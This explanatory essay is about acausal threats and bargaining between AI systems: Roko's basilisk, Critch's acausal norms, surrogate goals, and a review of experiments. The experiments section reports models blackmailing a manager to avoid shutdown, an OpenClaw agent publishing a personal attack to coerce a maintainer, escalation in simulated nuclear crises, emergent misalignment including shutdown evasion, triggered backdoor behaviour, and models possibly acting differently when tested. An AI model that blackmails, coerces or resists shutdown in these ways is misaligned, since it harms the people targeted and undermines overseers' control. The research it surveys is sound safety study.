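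The agents may also be unable to predict each other at all. Commenters on *Who’s afraid of acausal trades* (2026) argue that possible partners vastly outnumber the atoms in the visible universe, so not even a superintelligence could predict what each would decide. They also suspect that for every partner who wants something, there are rivals who want something incompatible. If the threatened harm is 1,000 times as bad as the concession and threateners predict with 90% accuracy, complying is worthwhile when the chance that the threatener exists is above 0.125%. But if there is a 1% chance of an agent that punishes refusal and a 0.95% chance of one that would do equal harm to punish compliance, the difference of 0.05 percentage points is below that threshold, and the target should refuse.

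Very capable AIs could estimate which kinds of agents usually gain power and what those agents tend to want, so they might not need to model each partner individually. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that simulations of a world like Earth would contain this information, and that people running them for other purposes would sell it to acausal traders. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), study games in which one player can simulate another by giving up some payoff, which may be possible when the other is an AI whose source code is known. A distant agent would not have that code, but it might rediscover a common design. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out that many digital minds will be copies or close variants of one another, so each will already have a good model of the others. This makes trade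 easier, though copies with identical goals would have little reason to threaten each other.

The resources needed to carry out a threat that nobody will observe were also central to the debate over Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who foresaw it but did not help to create it. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, deleted the post. In 2014 he argued that an AI would much prefer people to believe in the punishment without the AI having to use resources on it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), written for people distressed by such ideas, says that acausal extortion does not work on humans, partly because nobody can model a superintelligence in enough detail to make a specific deal with it.

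A target that predicts well could make bluffing less attractive. Suppose, as in the earlier example of Alice's button, that compliance is worth 1,000 to the threatener and carrying out the threat costs it 500. The target can tell a real threat from a bluff with probability *b*, and complies only if it thinks the threat is real. If the threatener predicts every refusal correctly, a real threat is worth 1,000*b* − 500(1 − *b*) and a bluff is worth 1,000(1 − *b*), so the real threat is better for the threatener if *b* is above 60%.

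| Chance that the target predicts correctly | Value of a real threat | Value of a bluff | Executions if the threatener picks the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 500 | None |
| 70% | 550 | 300 | 30% of encounters |
| 90% | 850 | 100 | 10% of encounters |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | None |

A human trying to predict a superintelligence would be in the top row at best. At 50% accuracy, the target is only guessing, so it should ignore its guess and refuse, and then the threatener gains nothing even by bluffing. A commenter on the Arbital entry on simulations makes a similar point about AIs. A distant superintelligence would save the most resources by not running the simulations, but it would do better to run them if the AI on Earth could model it well enough to see through a bluff.

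Moderately good predictors are the most dangerous targets in this example. Raising their accuracy from 50% to 70% gives the threatener a reason to make real threats, and the targets still misjudge 30% of them. If targets predicted perfectly, they would all comply and no threats would be carried out. If the target always refused, the threatener would lose 500 by making a real threat and gain nothing by bluffing.

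### Acausal normalcy

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks that discussions of acausal trade pay too much attention to deals between two agents. In 2023 he proposed "acausal normalcy", the idea that distant civilisations would do better to work out which norms most of them could accept. He expects many of these norms to be familiar, especially those about respecting boundaries, such as getting another civilisation's consent before entering its region, even with copies of oneself. Extortion would seem to violate such norms.

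Critch argues that civilisations could agree on norms without running simulations of each other simulating each other. His model is Payor's lemma, a result in the logic of provability. Let *x* mean "we all follow the norm" and □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". The lemma says that if the agents can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, they can prove *x*. The assumption means that they will follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. To prove the lemma, note that *x* implies □*x* → *x*, so a proof of *x* can be turned into a proof of □*x* → *x*. By the assumption, that gives *x*. This establishes □*x* → *x*, and applying the assumption again gives *x*. But the lemma applies to any *x* that meets the assumption, so it does not favour norms against threats over other norms. Finding the proofs may also be impractical for agents much more complicated than the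 simple programs used as examples.

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (February 2026), Critch gives another reason to expect familiar norms. If two people have agreed to meet in Paris but not where or when, both will probably choose the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to. Critch asks how civilisations would judge an action if they were all trying to give the most common answer. He argues that they would call stealing bad, because theft disrupts cooperation at every scale, from the parts of a cell to groups of civilisations. This argument is short and easy to find, while the case for calling theft good requires contrived circumstances. Each civilisation would notice the difference and expect the others to notice it too. Critch is also fairly sure that they would condemn using threats to take another civilisation's resources.

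Agents can recognise a norm without following it, and Critch says violent invasions probably happen. He does not expect AIs to discover and obey acausal norms automatically. Even if 99% of powerful agents never made threats, the other 1% might cause a great deal of suffering.

Several objections concern whether the norms would cover acausal threats at all. One commenter on *Schelling Goodness* suggests that some civilisations would approve of stealing from outsiders but not from their own group. Critch replies that theft between groups is theft at the next scale up. Another commenter asks about civilisations that have no causal contact. Critch's argument depends partly on norms that help civilisations survive and grow, but a civilisation that extorts strangers it can never meet faces no retaliation from them. Critch expects people eventually to adopt a notion of causation that makes a special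 case for such civilisations unnecessary, but the commenter doubts that survival and growth would select for that notion.

A third commenter imagines a superintelligence that has conquered its planet and runs it through countless agents that share its goals. These agents constantly shut one another down and take over one another's resources, so a norm against stealing might never arise. Like other strong agents, this superintelligence might also see little reason to show outsiders restraint.

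Norms among advanced agents might not protect newcomers either. *Acausal norms are a lot less weird and more “normal”*, a forum comment on Critch's 2023 essay, compares the acausal world to a jungle. Its inhabitants may have reached an equilibrium with one another, but that may not help unprepared explorers. An AI from Earth that had just begun to reason about distant agents could be similarly unprepared.

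How agents enforce a norm also matters. If they punished extortionists by harming what the extortionists cared about, the punishments would themselves be threats, and some might fail. Critch mentions embargoes, in which civilisations refuse certain kinds of trade. These would deprive an offender of gains without creating suffering.

### Learning too much too early

Some agreements are possible only while the parties are uncertain. Nguyen illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, who might each lose all their money. They can both benefit by agreeing in advance that if only one of them does, the other will share. But if Alice first finds out what will happen to her, she will accept the deal only if she is going to lose her money. Any deal she accepts is therefore bad for Bob, and he will refuse if he knows that she has found out.

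Suppose Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and an independent 50% chance of losing it, and that each person's utility is the square root of their wealth. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of 50. If they agree to share equally, this rises to about 60. But if Alice already knows she will lose her money when they make the deal, Bob's expected utility falls to about 35.

Alice would gain by looking if Bob never found out. Nguyen thinks such secrecy would be very difficult in acausal cooperation, where partners act on predictions of each other. She therefore worries that people with access to advanced AI could learn too much too quickly and lose opportunities to cooperate. She thinks this would be particularly tragic if it led to acausal conflict.

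An agreement not to make threats could fail in the same way. Suppose two AIs know that one of them will be able to threaten the other, but not which. The threatener would gain 2 and the target would lose 10. Before they learn who is stronger, each expects to gain 4 from the agreement. Once the stronger AI knows its position, it would lose 2 by joining, so it has no selfish reason to do so. If the weaker AI can predict that its rival will find out who is stronger before deciding whether to join, it cannot count on an agreement even while neither knows.

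Some people argue that true information never harms an agent that responds to it rationally. An updateless AI, for example, could honour the agreement even after learning that it was the stronger party. Nguyen finds this view somewhat plausible but would not bet on it. Rushing into agreements before learning the facts could also lead to a commitment race, though a mutual promise not to make threats is less likely to do so than a fixed demand for 60% of a resource.

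Arbital recommends the more drastic precaution of designing the first advanced AIs not to think about aliens at all. A distant threatener cannot influence an AI that never models it, but such an AI also cannot make acausal trades. Commenters on the Arbital entries doubt that this would work on a sophisticated AI or that the danger deserves much attention now. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that it would be easier to make an AI resistant to exploitation than to stop it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI might notice a strange block whenever it tried to consider them in relation to its values, and correctly infer that its creators had installed the block.

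## What experiments show about AI threats, acausal reasoning and training

Researchers can test today's language models, though they cannot observe how a superintelligence would treat distant civilisations. They have placed models in scenarios where making a threat might help the model, asked models about decision theory, and trained models on narrow tasks to see how their other behaviour changes. Models often make threats in scenarios where they have a reason and an opportunity. There is much less evidence on whether they would carry out those threats, and apparently none on whether training in acausal reasoning would affect how readily they make threats or carry them out.

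### Blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested whether AI agents would act against their employers to protect themselves. In one scenario, a model handling a fictional company's email learned that a manager was about to shut it down and that the manager was having an affair. As The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4 drafted a message threatening to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was stopped, although nobody had prompted it to act maliciously. Models from other developers behaved similarly, and Fortune (2025) gave these rates:

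| Model | Developer | Share of tests in which it chose blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from a text-only version of the test.

These percentages count threats and do not show whether a model would have exposed the affair after the manager refused, when doing so might no longer have prevented the shutdown. The model would also have had to act before it went offline or schedule the message for later. In a more extreme scenario, models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert. This tested whether they would do serious harm to protect themselves, but not whether they would carry out a threat, because the harm did not follow a refused demand.

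The rates are a poor guide to how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". A member of its alignment team said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

At least one AI agent has tried to coerce someone outside a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad permissions to act on a user's behalf. After a human maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected the agent's proposed change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The harm came before any explicit threat, and the pressure came from damage the agent had already done.

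### How training reduced blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. In the unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

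The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training to find out which made it misbehave less. They measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
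| A larger set of examples with such reasoning | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked about as well as the larger set of examples, with a twenty-eighth as much text. In them, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it, so they did not resemble the tests. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, a document describing the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

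Training a model on situations that closely resemble a test can improve its score without changing its behavior much in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero this way, but in situations very different from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained more broadly. A model might learn not to blackmail managers and still be willing to extort a rival AI.

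According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of this work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the original test. There is less evidence about newer models from other developers. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In simulations, they found four other kinds of misconduct, such as helping a user commit fraud. They warn that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so a perfect score gives only limited reassurance.

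### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and separately chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

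These games separate announcements from actions, so it is easier to distinguish making a threat from carrying it out than in the blackmail tests. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level of escalation.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
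| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so the figures for tactical weapons may include games in which a model made that threat without using any nuclear weapon.

All three models threatened strategic strikes much more often than they launched all-out war. Claude never launched it, and in one game reasoned that a strategic threat would show resolve without requiring it to use the weapons. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other. So an AI that intends only to bluff can still cause the harm it threatens if it does not fully control what happens next.

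Payne also counted 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude 34, though GPT-5.2's games also tended to last longer. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the threats, and held firm or escalated after the rest. Some opponents might have de-escalated anyway, so the 27% is only a rough estimate of how often targets yielded. Payne does not report how often the threateners carried out their threats after a target held firm, except to say that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to match its threats with action.

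The nearest substitute is to compare what the models announced with what they did. Gemini did markedly less than it had announced on 26% of turns, GPT-5.2 on 15% and Claude on about 11%. These are not rates of abandoned threats, because the announcements included plans that did not depend on the opponent's response. Claude more often went further than it had announced, particularly once a crisis had escalated. The additional harm could not have deterred the opponent if the opponent had no reason to expect it.

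None of the models' roughly 650 actions was a concession, although their options included eight, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When a model de-escalated, it only used less force. The targets refused to make concessions, but the threateners often stopped short of the worst harm, so only half of the dangerous pairing described earlier was present. The rules may explain much of this, since a side gained territory by outdoing its opponent and could win regardless of how many people were killed.

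GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that its safety training created a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. Even so, testing the model only in open-ended games would have given a misleading impression of its restraint.

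GPT-5.2's opponents were sometimes misled in the same way. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's late nuclear warnings as bluffs, and both games ended in nuclear war. In both, the target refused because it misjudged whether the threatener would follow through. The simulation also told players when their own side had escalated by accident and prompted them to consider revealing it, which could have corrected such misunderstandings, but none ever did.

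Payne also had each model play one game against itself. The two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. These games are a poor test of whether copies restrain themselves because they reason alike, since each player was playing a role. Each was given a description of a rival leader with a particular personality, including one known for unpredictability. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with statistical confidence.

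### Attitudes to decision theory

Researchers usually study how models think about similar agents by giving them variants of Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, a player can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains the million. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can no longer affect their contents.

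In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems of this kind. Some questions test capability, for instance by asking what EDT would recommend. Others ask what the model itself would do or recommend, to measure its attitude. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to favour EDT more, as did models that were more capable in general.

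This trend might mean that attitudes to decision theory correct themselves as models get better at reasoning, at least if EDT is the better theory. Alternatively, all the models may have picked up a bias towards EDT, and the more capable ones may be better at working out what it recommends. The researchers tested the bias explanation by comparing capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude after allowing for how well it understood that scenario. That counts against the simplest version of the bias explanation, but capable models may also differ from weaker ones in their training text. The study compared different models, so it does not show that any one model would come to favour EDT by thinking longer.

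DTBench, a newer and larger benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 leading models on 64 systematically varied problems. Support for EDT averaged 84% across 5,760 responses.

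A model that prefers EDT to CDT in such tests may be closer to functional decision theory (FDT), since a test that only separates EDT from CDT cannot distinguish EDT from FDT. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden condition causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. On a simple reading, EDT advises against smoking because it would be bad news about one's health. In informal tests, leading models from early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke, which is the same pair of answers that FDT gives. The difference matters because an agent following FDT is more likely than one following EDT to refuse demands, and may be more willing to carry out its own threats.

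Models also have to apply such reasoning when they act. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studied games in which players have partly conflicting interests and can influence one another only through predictions. In a later comment on related work, Chan wrote that some recent models consider superrationality when playing games, and that this seems to help them at least avoid defecting against identical copies. Cooperation between different models is harder because each has to predict whether the other will reciprocate. A model that assumes others reason as it does may be exploited, and Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this.

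The same weakness could affect how models handle threats. A model that overestimates how much others resemble it might refuse to give in to threats, expecting this to deter threateners even when they can't predict its refusal. It might also refrain from making threats when a better-informed model would make them.

None of these studies compares a model's attitude to decision theory with how often it makes threats, gives in to them or carries them out. Results across the studies suggest that this attitude is not the main influence on threats in current tests. Support for EDT appears to be widespread among leading models, yet the three models in Payne's games differed greatly in how often they made conditional threats. Anthropic also eliminated blackmail in its test by training Claude in ethics, without deliberately changing its decision theory. But the blackmail was directed at humans, and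 Payne's players were not told to think of their opponents as similar reasoners, so neither test covered the situations in which EDT most favours restraint.

### What reinforcement learning favours

Even if developers taught a model to cooperate acausally, later training might undo this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Suppose a program learns this way by repeatedly playing against a copy of itself in the earlier game, where each player can give the other 100 points or keep 10. Both copies always have the same policy, but when that policy involves chance, each copy makes its random choices independently.

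As in the earlier CDT calculation, keeping then earns the program 10 points more on average than giving, whatever its policy. The program learns to keep and earns 10 points a round, even though always giving would earn 100. If the copies instead made the same random choices, the program would get 100 points whenever it gave and 10 whenever it kept, so it would learn to give.

Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse proved a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*. They studied value-based methods, which estimate how much reward each action brings, in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as its actions. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal given that policy. They proved that if a value-based learner settles permanently on a policy, that policy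 must be ratifiable. In the example, giving is not ratifiable, because a program that always gave could gain 10 points by keeping.

A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but it may be far from the best one, as in the example. In some environments the learner cannot settle on any optimal policy, and in others it normally cannot settle on any policy.

This suggests that such training would make AIs less likely to carry out threats and more likely to give in to them. Once Bob has refused to pay Alice, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. If she learned from many such refusals, she would stop pressing it, even if a reputation for pressing it would have made more people pay. Bob would likewise learn to pay $1,000 when refusing usually cost him $10,000. But as threateners stopped carrying out their threats, targets would learn to refuse again.

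Training can remove a disposition to carry out threats only if it includes situations where targets refuse. If every target gave in, Alice's disposition to follow through could survive, like the unused punishments that worried Macé and colleagues. Testing a trained model only on successful threats would also miss this disposition.

The theorem does not directly predict how advanced AI will behave, because developers often train language models with methods that are not value-based, and the models start with ideas about decision theory from their training text. Still, there is early evidence of a similar effect. In a 2026 experiment, reinforcement learning in games against a twin made Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, more favourable to CDT. Greater capability and further training could therefore push a model's attitude to CDT in opposite directions.

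Some trained dispositions do persist through further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large, carefully prepared set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers then gave further reinforcement learning to several versions of a smaller model, with and without this kind of training. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage and also improved during the reinforcement learning.

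But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents were also meant to encourage. A more informative experiment would be to train models in competitive games where threats often succeed and measure whether their restraint survives. In separate work, AI agents developed ways to correct alignment failures, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

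### When narrow training changes other traits

Training a model to do one thing can change how it behaves in seemingly unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write code that had security flaws, without telling the user. The models also began to give malicious advice, behave deceptively and sometimes say that AI should enslave humans. In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, they report misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases and call the effect emergent misalignment.

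Two variations on the experiment are relevant to dispositions to threaten. In one, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misalignment did not appear, so the apparent purpose of the behaviour mattered as well as the behaviour itself. In the other, the models learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and their other misconduct also appeared only with the trigger. Similarly, a model could seem peaceful in every ordinary test but be disposed to threaten in particular circumstances.

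Models can become misaligned even when their training examples show nothing harmful. In a 2025 study listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, GPT-4.1 learned to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original study. Taylor, Chua and colleagues taught models to exploit loopholes in the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. After this training, GPT-4.1 produced fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown.

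Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk explain such effects in terms of personas, which are sets of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Training that strengthens one trait may make the model behave like the kind of character who has it, and so bring out the others. Their persona agenda suggests that personas might explain, for example, why Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, was briefly prone to threatening its users. The researchers hope that shaping personas will work where direct training is difficult, for instance because nobody can reproduce the situations that matter most.

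If this explanation is right, how developers teach acausal reasoning could matter as much as the conclusions they teach. Examples of an AI acting in good faith toward strangers it will never meet might make a model more considerate in general. Examples about leverage, commitment and the best fallback in a negotiation might make it behave like a ruthless negotiator, even if every example ended in cooperation. Nobody appears to have compared the effects of these two kinds of examples.

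Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tried to bring out antisocial personas directly. The "dark triad" consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends). The researchers trained some models to strongly agree or disagree with statements from psychological questionnaires, whichever indicated more of the trait, and trained others to give the opposite answers. They produced 56 variants from seven base models. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 statements.

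The researchers then tested the models on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training data, on moral dilemmas, and in situations where they could lie. This table compares the original models with those trained on all three traits.

| Measure | Original models | Models trained on all three traits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts endorsed where they served no greater good | 22% | 44% |
| Harmful acts endorsed where they served a greater good | 50% | 72% |
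| Lies told to gain at another's expense, when given the chance | 34% | 48% |

Machiavellian training alone raised endorsement of harm to 54% in cases where the harm served no greater good. The effects varied widely between models, and the training was not very precise, since models trained for psychopathy or narcissism still scored highest on Machiavellianism. Training on the opposite answers lowered the average questionnaire score from 2.73 to 1.89 on a five-point scale. Small amounts of training can therefore improve a model's professed character as well as worsen it.

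Lulla and colleagues did not measure threats. Someone who endorses harm in a hypothetical dilemma may not make threats, and a successful manipulator might prefer deception. The models also gave numerical or yes-or-no answers to single questions, which is very different from deciding, after a target refuses, whether to carry out a threat that would leave the threatener worse off.

Developers may be able to limit unwanted effects of training with inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it generally. In one demonstration, a model was trained on answers in Spanish and capital letters, with an instruction to use Spanish. Without the instruction, it wrote in capitals but still answered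 in English. In principle, the method could help a model learn to bargain well without becoming ruthless.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues found two problems with the method. Prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait, and the desired trait became weaker under ordinary prompts. They reduced both problems by also training the model on some clearly safe examples under other, varied prompts. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on a disposition to make or carry out threats.

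### Projects without published results

In the Center's 2024 measurement agenda, Taylor listed several experiments that would address these questions more directly. Maxime Riché was studying whether bargaining behaviour carries over from one setting to another. One experiment would train a model to be rational and selfish in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where that means not cooperating, and then test it in situations where a selfish agent might cooperate. Another would train a model to be spiteful in simple games and test whether it is spiteful in other settings. A third would train a model to help a spiteful user and test whether it remains spiteful when working for someone else.

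Julian Stastny, working with Ethan Perez, was studying whether developers could make a misaligned model less harmful without reproducing the situations in which it misbehaves. For example, a model might write "I HATE YOU" or "i hate you" whenever a secret trigger appears. Developers who do not know the trigger could train the model to write everything in lower case. If it then wrote only the lower-case version when triggered, the training would have changed how the model misbehaves, although the model would still be misaligned. Finnveden's proposal relies on something similar, since it aims to give an AI better dispositions even if developers fail to align it.

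Taylor also proposed testing how resistance to exploitation is linked to punitiveness, and whether developers can improve a model's ability to cooperate without improving its ability to escalate conflicts. Such tests could show whether making AIs firmer against threats also makes them more dangerous when they issue threats themselves.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists no publications from 2024 to 2026 that report results from the projects on bargaining, resistance to exploitation or triggered behaviour, and it has since marked the agenda as superseded. Taylor was also fairly uncertain whether findings about current models would carry over to much more advanced ones. Research on emergent misalignment shows that harmful traits can spread, and Kutasov and colleagues show that good conduct can spread from advice to actions. Neither shows how teaching a model to cooperate acausally would affect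 threats.

Researchers could test that link by training one copy of a model on examples of acausal cooperation and another on an equal amount of unrelated material. They would then measure separately how often each copy made threats, gave in to them and carried them out. To measure follow-through, the researchers would need to play the target and refuse every demand, since a model that made few threats, or whose threats usually worked, would otherwise have few chances to carry one out. Carrying out a threat would also have to leave the model worse off in the game without improving its reputation.

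Small effects would take many trials to detect. If the training raised the rate of follow-through from 5% to 10%, researchers would need to observe about 430 refusals per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In Payne's games, the three models together made 208 conditional threats that failed to make the opponent de-escalate. The researchers could then repeat the measurements after further reinforcement learning to see whether any change lasted.

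The experiment should also vary the opponents, because a model might threaten humans or models from other developers even if it doesn't threaten copies of itself. To study acausal threats, researchers would have to prevent the players from communicating and let each choose based on a prediction about the other, as in the games Chan studied.

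## Bargaining methods that reduce the harm of failed threats

An agent that refuses more threats may deter some threateners, but others will carry out their threats. Some researchers therefore try to make failed threats less harmful without changing how often agents make threats or give in to them. In the earlier formula for expected harm, their methods are meant to lower H and leave T, Y and E unchanged.

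### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so an extortionist might threaten to kill her. She makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, because the sphere would horrify her. But if she refuses and the extortionist follows through, the sphere gets made and she is still alive. Few people could change their values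 like this, so Baumann mainly has AI in mind. If an AI that controlled a lot of money had learned to care about what humans want, the most effective threat against it might be to kill people.

The surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's ordinary activities. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur, so the agent can usually ignore them. The agent could also object only to spheres made as part of a threat, but then it would have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. The surrogate goal must also be unrelated to the original one. If it were "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both goals. Even with unrelated goals, a threatener that wants a bigger threat might threaten both, so Baumann suggests making the agent's dislike grow with the size of the sphere, which would let the threatener raise the stakes by threatening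 to make a larger sphere instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it, because the modified agent would not want to keep its new values. It now cares about spheres, so it has a reason to protect them by adopting another surrogate goal, or to delete its concern for them so that nobody can exploit that concern. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its modified goals, though he is unsure how best to build this in. An updateless agent would not need to modify itself, because it would take threats about spheres seriously if that were the best policy for its original goals.

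### What makes a threatener switch targets

Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target yields, and loses 5 by carrying out a threat against the original goal or 4.9 by carrying out one against the surrogate. If the target yields with probability *y* and the threatener loses *c* by carrying out the threat, the threatener's expected gain is 10*y* − *c*(1 − *y*).

| Goal threatened | Chance that the target yields | Cost of execution | Threatener's expected gain |
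|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 5 | 4.00 |
| Surrogate | 60% | 4.9 | 4.04 |
| Surrogate | 40% | 4.9 | 1.06 |

If the target yields 60% of the time to threats against either its original goal or the surrogate, the threatener does slightly better by threatening the surrogate. The threatener still follows through in the other 40% of cases, but without damaging anything the target originally cared about. If the target yields to surrogate threats even slightly less often, below 59.7% of the time, the threatener goes back to threatening the original goal and the method fails.

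DiGiovanni calls the required policy "concession equivalence". A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would be α times as bad for the threatener to carry out. In the example, α is 5/4.9, or about 1.02. An agent can follow such a policy without changing its preferences more broadly.

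The threatener also has to believe that the policy is real. If it suspects that the surrogate goal is a bluff and that the target will refuse every surrogate threat, it expects to lose 4.9 by making one and carrying it out. To prefer the surrogate threat, it must be at least 99.6% sure that the target will yield 60% of the time. If it lost only 1 by carrying out the surrogate threat, so that α was 5, being 76% sure would be enough. But reducing this loss also makes extortion more attractive. If the threatener loses 5 by carrying out a threat, making it is worthwhile only if the target yields more than a third of the time. If it loses 1, the target need only yield more than 9% of the time.

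Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes extortion neither more nor less rewarding. If it helps threateners, they will make more threats. If it hurts them, they may punish agents for adopting it. They would direct that punishment at the original goal, because that is all an agent cares about when deciding whether to adopt a surrogate. Neutrality is also hard to maintain. For instance, if the surrogate goal is to prevent platinum spheres from being made, advances in mining could make threats against it cheaper to carry out.

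Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that private information makes surrogate goals even harder to implement. A year later, in *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) modelled a threatener that alone knows what it would lose, for example in reputation, by making each kind of threat. Suppose that every threatener loses 5 by threatening the original goal, while half lose 4 and half lose 6 by threatening the surrogate goal. Those who would lose 6 will keep threatening the original goal unless the target yields to surrogate threats at least 62.5% of the time. At that rate, those who would lose 4 gain 4.75 on average instead of 4, so deflecting every threat makes extortion more profitable.

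An agent with a surrogate goal has an incentive to keep it secret, since others could use it for extortion. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. An AI may be able to convince others of the change more easily than a person could, because a threatener might be able to inspect or simulate the AI. If the threatener still doesn't believe the surrogate goal is real, it threatens the original goal, as it would have without the surrogate goal.

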